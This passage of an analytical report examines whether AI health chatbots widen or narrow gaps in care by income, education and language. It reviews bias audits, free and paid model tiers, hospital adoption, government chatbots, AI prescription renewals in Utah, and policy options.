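*Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, on four versions of each medical exam question. For three of them, GPT-5.5 rewrote the question in the style of a person with low literacy, an everyday user or a university-educated user, without changing the clinical facts. The fourth, meant to represent an expert user, kept the original question and added instructions to reason step by step.

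Jin and colleagues also tested a remedy, a program that rewrites every question into a clear standard form before the model answers it. For example, it replaced "3 HIV medicines" with the term a doctor would use, and sorted a rambling account into history, medicines and examination findings.

| Style of the question | Correct answers | Correct after automatic rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Low literacy | 82.4% | 83.4% |
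| Everyday | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| University-educated | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| Expert user | 83.4% | 83.9% |

Only the one-point gap between the low-literacy and expert versions was statistically significant. Jin and colleagues made ten comparisons, and ten independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 40% of the time. The gap between the low-literacy and university-educated versions, which is the better measure of inequality by education, was half a point and not significant.

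Rewriting the questions halved the gap between the low-literacy and expert versions to half a point, but this is weak evidence that rewriting makes answers more equal. The test was too small to distinguish the remaining gap from either no gap or the original one. The rewriting program also added guidance on how to reason, which may explain why it improved the answers to every style of question.

In this test, plain wording lowered performance by at most one percentage point when the message contained all the facts. In the Oxford experiment, models working alone scored about 60 points higher than people using them, partly because users left out symptoms. A program that only rewrites messages cannot add a symptom the user left out, and it may misinterpret an ambiguous message. Asking for missing facts would therefore probably help people with little schooling more than rewriting their messages.

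### Languages with little digital text

Newer models do considerably better in languages with little digital text than the models in the BMJ's 2024 analysis did. In the Rwandan study of community health workers' questions, published in 2026, scores fell only slightly when the models answered in Kinyarwanda, one of these languages, and the models still outscored the local clinicians.

AI models still do better in some languages than in others. In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) put the same exam questions to 36 models in many languages and found gaps in scores of up to 24% between languages with plenty of digital text and those with little. The questions covered many subjects besides health, and some of the models were weak.

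Exam questions and questions from trained health workers also use fairly standard language. A patient may write in dialect, mix two languages or spell words as they sound, so the model must handle an unfamiliar language and unusual wording at once. Bias may differ between languages too. Young and Matthews tested only in English, and they say it is an open question whether training that reduces bias in English also reduces it in other languages.

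People who depend on an interpreter have the most to gain from a chatbot that works in their own language. But they may be unable to check its advice, because the reliable websites available in English may not exist in their language.

### When a different answer is a better one

A good doctor does not give everyone the same advice, so the differences an audit counts as possible faults may be appropriate. An uninsured patient, unlike an insured one, may need to hear about a free clinic or a cheaper version of a medicine. Patients with equal need should get the same judgement of how urgent their problem is and what treatment would help, but they may need different ways of getting that treatment. *Algorithmic fairness in AI-based fitness advice*, an audit of exercise plans for matched users in richer and poorer American counties, therefore treats a difference as a possible disparity and not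 as proof of discrimination.

When a chatbot adapts its advice to a patient's circumstances, it matters most whether it tells the patient what it has changed. A low-income patient who is told that a scan would be advisable, and where it costs least, can decide whether to have it, but if the chatbot leaves out the scan on the assumption that the patient can't pay, the patient never learns that it was advisable. Most audits record only the final recommendation, so they can't distinguish tactful advice about cost from a lower standard of care.

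The patients in audits are also artificial. Real patients can ask why a chatbot did not suggest a scan, and few records begin by stating that the patient has a high income. Young and Matthews point out that an explicit label may make a model more careful than an indirect clue would. Names, the usual alternative to labels, can also mislead. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate pain lower for White men than for every other group, but the difference came mainly from one name, Greg Baker. The model gave the other White man's name much the same ratings as the rest.

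Audits also measure how a model responds when it is given a detail about the patient, but not how often models receive such details in real use. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers on the *Nature Medicine* audit, told Down To Earth that the real-world scale of the problem is unknown. Suppose a model fails to recommend a useful test to 5% of the patients who tell it they are poor, and one poor user in ten reveals their income. The bias would then affect 0.5% of poor users. That share would rise if chatbots remembered earlier conversations or read medical records that mention insurance. Bias triggered by spelling and style doesn't depend on such disclosure, so it could affect more people, even if it affected each of them less.

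### Bias among clinicians

AI systems should be compared with the care people would otherwise get, and clinicians' decisions also vary with the patient's background. Olah, Gaisano and Hwang (2013), in *The effect of socioeconomic status on access to primary care*, audited family doctors' offices in Toronto by telephone. Callers who said they worked for a bank got an appointment 22.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for callers who said they received welfare. Public insurance covers family doctors' visits in Ontario, so ability to pay could not explain the difference.

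Young and Matthews summarise similar evidence on pain. In one experiment, half of the White medical students and junior doctors held false beliefs about how Black and White people's bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. In a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 60% of women and 67% of men got pain relief, and 45% of women and 56% of men got opioids.

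Aljohani and colleagues cite studies in which emergency triage ratings differed by sex, ethnicity, language and insurance, but it is hard to tell from such records whether the patients were equally ill. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes a way around this problem, in which researchers train a model to copy the triage decisions in a hospital's records, then swap the patient's gender in each record and compare the model's ratings. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a study at Bordeaux University Hospital that used paired comparisons on more than 150,000 admissions. Patients got a less urgent rating about 2.1% more often when the record described a woman.

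This cannot be compared directly with the rates of 9.9% to 43.8% in *EQUITRIAGE*, because those count changes in both directions, and many may cancel out. A direct comparison would give the same pairs of cases to doctors and models. Wong, for example, did not show the headache message to doctors, who might also have been less likely to send the young woman to hospital.

Evidence suggests that some newer models show less racial bias in pain care than clinicians do, at least on short written cases. It does not support the same conclusion about income, because audits have produced conflicting results even on which patients the models favour.

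A biased model may do more harm than a biased doctor because it can repeat the same error in millions of conversations, whereas a patient treated poorly by one doctor may do better with another. But bias in a model is easier to find and correct. Researchers can test it on thousands of pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's income, education or language, which would be impractical with a doctor, and a developer can retrain it for all its users at once.

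## Which AI tools different patients are offered, and what the tools replace

Even a model that gives rich and poor patients the same answers can widen the gap in care if some people use it alongside a doctor and others use it instead of one. Who gets which tool is the least documented part of the evidence on AI and access. The evidence comes mostly from companies' product pages, news reports and surveys of hospitals, which describe the tools on offer but seldom what happened to patients.

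### Free and paid chatbots

ChatGPT answers health questions on its free plan, but most subscribers get a stronger model. The table shows which models ordinary chats used in the second half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

| Month | Free plan | Plus plan |
|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated |
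| October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |

In October, the strongest option in ordinary chats ran on GPT-6 Astra, which individuals could get only with a plan that cost at least $100 a month.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay* reports that July's free model scored lower than the paid one on OpenAI's test of difficult health questions, although both beat answers written by doctors. The gap may be small. In August, OpenAI compared its new models, the free Luna and the paid Sol, with GPT-5.5 Instant on questions about finance, medicine and law. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, Luna gave about 62% fewer replies with at least one factual error, and Sol 68% fewer. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 10 of every 100 replies, Luna would make them in 3.8 and Sol in 3.2. By this measure, free users gained far more from getting Luna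 than they would from then upgrading to Sol.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and The Decoder's testers found the difference in quality obvious. But a stronger model would not solve the main problem in the Oxford experiment, where people left out symptoms or failed to pick out the right suggestion.

Other limits on the free plan may matter more to patients. Free users can send unlimited text messages, but OpenAI restricts how many files they can upload, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). Someone with a long hospital letter and several photographs of a rash may reach a limit. Only subscribers can upload audio, such as a recording of an appointment, but free users can talk to ChatGPT by voice, which helps people who read with difficulty.

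### Chatbots that read medical records

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 for a small group of users, excluding most of Europe. In July it opened the feature to American adults on every plan, including the free one. HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026) describes a connection between Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and records from more than 50,000 health care organisations. Anthropic launched this connection for paying users only.

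A free feature is of little use to people with no records to connect. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* lists the accepted sources as the patient portals of some American providers, Apple Health, One Medical and Function Health. Apple Health requires an iPhone, One Medical's clinics charge a membership fee, and Function Health sells laboratory tests by subscription. Many uninsured Americans rarely see a doctor, so they have few recent results in any portal.

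It is less clear how much they miss. ChatGPT Health gave more accurate advice on written cases that included test results, but real records can also mislead a chatbot. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes how Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT Health his Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F, and a different grade each time he uploaded the same data. His doctor and the cardiologist Eric Topol thought he was quite healthy. This was one man's experience with an early version, and watch data are less reliable than laboratory results.

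### Which hospitals adopt AI and check it

Safety-net hospitals, which treat many uninsured and Medicaid patients, often have little money for new software or for staff to test it. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used AI or other predictive models, for instance to identify inpatients likely to get worse. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked them for bias.

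Hospitals with high operating margins and those in a larger system were more likely to run these checks. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a federal analysis of the 2024 survey, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI and that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use it.

Poorer hospitals may catch up in using AI before they catch up in checking that it works. Most hospitals that use predictive models get them from the company that supplies their electronic records, so a small hospital can adopt one without developing its own. It still needs staff to test whether a model trained on other hospitals' patients works for its own patients. A poorer hospital could therefore go from having no AI to having AI that nobody has tested on its patients.

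These surveys mainly cover predictive models, not generative AI, and they do not measure whether patients benefited. Adopting a tool slowly harms patients only if the tool works, and in Kenya better notes did not clearly lead to better health.

Some generative tools save staff time, which a hospital can spend on patients. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026) describes a pilot at AdventHealth, an American hospital group, where staff phone patients after they leave hospital. When ChatGPT wrote up the calls, paperwork fell from 10 to 20 minutes a call to about 5, and each staff member could make 12 to 14 calls a day instead of about 8. OpenAI, which sells the product, reported these figures. If the gain is real, patients of hospitals that cannot afford such software will miss out on the extra calls.

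### Government and health service chatbots

A public chatbot could give everyone the same tool, whatever they can pay. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, which answers questions using official government sources. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports that Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok were used in its development and that it is not yet connected to federal agencies' services. President Trump has ordered agencies to help connect it. Connecting it to those services could improve access more than its answers do, because about half of uninsured Americans qualify for Medicaid or subsidised insurance, and in the food assistance experiment, help with the application raised enrolment more than information alone did.

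The day after the launch, the doctor and journalist Céline Gounder published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). She asked the chatbot 37 questions, on subjects including autism and vaccines, and reported both right and wrong answers. Its health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Relying on official sources protects users from rumours on the web, but any error in official guidance passes into the replies.

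The government can also change what the chatbot will discuss. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that America.gov at first contradicted some of the president's claims and then stopped answering certain political questions. Those questions were not medical, but a similar change to health answers would do the most harm to people who have no doctor to ask.

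In England, by contrast, everyone can already see a GP free of charge. The government's *10 Year Health Plan for England* (2025) proposes an AI tool in the NHS App that would advise people on non-urgent problems and direct them to a suitable service. The main danger is that people who use the app will get appointments faster than those who phone or walk in, who are more likely to be old or poor. The NHS could detect this early if it published waiting times for each route by the deprivation of the patient's area.

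### When AI performs a clinical act

Most of these tools only give advice, but Utah has let AI do part of a doctor's job. In January 2026 the state began a trial in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Patients pay $4. The trial excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

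Doctronic reported that its AI chose the same treatment as doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is encouraging, but the cases did not involve prescription renewals, and the figure does not measure how patients fared afterwards. A renewal can also give someone a chance to take the patient's blood pressure or notice a side effect.

Renewal requires an earlier prescription, so the scheme cannot help someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure. It could help people who lost access to a doctor, for example when their insurance lapsed. To learn whether it narrows gaps in care, Utah would need to record how many users have no regular doctor, whether users keep taking their medicine, and how often they need emergency care.

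AI may take over other tasks too. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) cites a McKinsey report estimating that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care. The estimate may encourage insurers and hospitals to try using AI for that care, though it doesn't show that patients would be as well off.

### The argument that AI becomes second-class care

Barnhart and colleagues argue that health chatbots could entrench inequality while appearing to reduce it. In their account, people who cannot get care turn to a chatbot, whose fluent and sympathetic replies persuade them that it is an adequate substitute for a doctor, while richer patients see clinicians who use AI as an aid. Politicians then feel less pressure to pay for clinics, staff and insurance, because the poor appear to have somewhere to turn.

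Barnhart and colleagues suggest that even accurate chatbot answers could do harm. Someone who cannot afford a medicine might ask what happens after a missed dose. If the chatbot correctly replies that the immediate risk is low, the person may feel free to skip more doses, which can be fatal in conditions such as diabetes. Barnhart and colleagues also expect chatbots to encourage people to treat themselves. They cite an American survey in which 246 of 564 people (43.6%) had taken antibiotics without a prescription, partly because of the cost of a visit or a lack of insurance or transport.

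Barnhart and colleagues say that these harms are plausible but not yet fully established, and some evidence points the other way. Those 246 people took antibiotics for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and in Sichuan, patients offered a chatbot received fewer antibiotics. Someone who cannot pay for a medicine will probably ration it anyway, and a good chatbot might tell them which doses are dangerous to miss or where to find a cheaper version. The risk is greater when the chatbot answers only the literal question.

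The main reply to the argument is that many people have no doctor for a chatbot to replace. KTVU's *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts* quotes a researcher, Yadav, who says that people with a doctor should not give one up for AI, but that AI can be an important resource for people without one. About a third of the poorest recent users in Gallup's survey used AI because they could not pay for a visit, and their alternative may be no advice.

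This reply answers the claim that chatbots make their users worse off, but not the political claim. A chatbot could help every person who uses it and still make it easier for a government to leave them without a doctor. OpenAI acknowledges in *Keeping Patients First* that AI "will not, on its own, reopen a shuttered hospital" or restore a closed maternity unit. The document says AI can meanwhile help people interpret information, prepare for care and find their way around gaps in access, and help hospitals do more with limited resources as budgets tighten. Barnhart and colleagues fear that this kind of help will make the shortage easier to accept.

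So far, the political claim rests on little more than statements by officials. Kennedy has said AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The advocacy group Defend Public Health objects in *RFK Jr. Wants You to See A Chatbot Not Your Doctor* (2026) that information is only one element of care. Perrone's *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (2026) reports that Kennedy's department says it wants AI to help people make better decisions with their doctors.

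The recent losses of health coverage in the United States are also poor evidence that chatbots weaken support for public spending. Those losses result from decisions Congress made in 2025, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. Any such effect is more likely to appear in debates about whether to restore the coverage.

### What would show that AI is displacing care

Chatbots can displace care in two ways. A patient may skip a visit because of a chatbot's advice, or an institution may withdraw a service because a chatbot is available.

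Limited evidence suggests that some patients use AI in place of a medical visit. About one in seven recent users in Gallup's survey said they had skipped a visit because of AI's advice, but nobody knows how many of those visits were necessary. The Sichuan trial found no such effect, but its patients had already booked an appointment with a specialist.

The clearest sign of hospitals replacing doctors' time with AI comes from the two Chinese hospitals where the PreA chatbot shortened consultations. A hospital could use the time saved to see more patients or to employ fewer doctors, and these choices would affect access very differently.

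Small cuts to clinic services could cancel a large benefit from chatbots. Pew found that 28% of poorer adults use a chatbot for health. If that lowers each user's chance of going without needed care by 5 percentage points, 14 fewer in every 1,000 poorer adults would go without care. That gain would disappear if another 14 in every 1,000 lost care because a clinic closed its evening sessions.

Patients' own accounts would miss most of this, because people seldom know why a clinic changed its hours. Researchers would need to compare staff numbers, opening hours, appointments and waiting times before and after each clinic or insurer introduced AI, and against similar clinics and insurers that had not. They would also need to know patients' incomes or insurance. Otherwise, a health system could shorten its average wait by moving its Medicaid patients to a chatbot, and the records would not show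 which patients had been moved.

The second-class care argument would gain direct support if an insurer required members to consult a chatbot before it paid for a visit, or if a state cited AI as a reason for cutting a clinic's budget. A health system that saw more low-income patients in person after adopting AI would be evidence against the argument.

### Policy options

A government could provide free access to strong models by paying for subscriptions through Medicaid or by requiring companies to use their best model for health questions on free plans. OpenAI's figures suggest the gain in accuracy might be small. Lifting the limits on file uploads for medical documents could help more and would probably cost less.

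Barnhart and colleagues want chatbots to pass people directly to a nurse, clinic or other human service, though they concede that this does not remove the cost or distance that led people to a chatbot. The approach has some support from a study, summarised by OpenAI, of more than 155,000 American adults who could benefit from medicine that prevents HIV infection. Patients who used a chatbot that gave standard information and reminders were three times as likely to start the medicine as those who did not. Their appointment attendance was also higher (66% compared with 54%), and 80% of the chatbot's users came from racial and ethnic minorities.

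The comparison exaggerates the chatbot's effect if the people who chose to use it were already more eager to start treatment. A trial that offered the chatbot to a random half of patients would avoid this. The result would still apply only where patients have a clinic to attend, so requiring a handoff as a condition of funding works best when the funding also pays for the staff who receive the patients.

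**Testing by income and language.** Barnhart and colleagues call for safety and equity audits that look for triage failures, and would keep ChatGPT Health out of triage until it passes a set standard. They also want developers to judge these tools by whether they reduce unmet need, not by how much people use them. OpenAI proposes pilots in Medicaid and public hospitals, with regular public reports on patients' costs, waiting times and health, and on clinicians' time. The two proposals would work well together if the reports broke down the results by income, education and language. Safety-net and rural hospitals could share a testing service, because few of them can check every model on their own.

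**Limits on replacing clinicians.** OpenAI supports a ban on AI systems that present themselves as licensed clinicians. The ban would prevent deception, but an insurer could still offer its poorest members only an honestly labelled chatbot. A stronger rule would guarantee that anyone offered an AI service could choose a human instead, without a higher fee or a longer wait.

A ban on AI renewals would protect patients who need a check-up, but it would take a $4 service away from people who cannot pay for a visit. OpenAI recommends temporary trials of AI in clinical care, which regulators could suspend if the risk became unacceptable. Such trials would be a reasonable compromise if regulators also had to end any trial that reduced poorer patients' access to clinicians.

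None of these measures would provide care. Barnhart and colleagues therefore put more weight on universal access, mobile clinics and compulsory rural training for medical students. These cost much more than a chatbot, but they provide the examinations, tests and treatment that a chatbot can only recommend.
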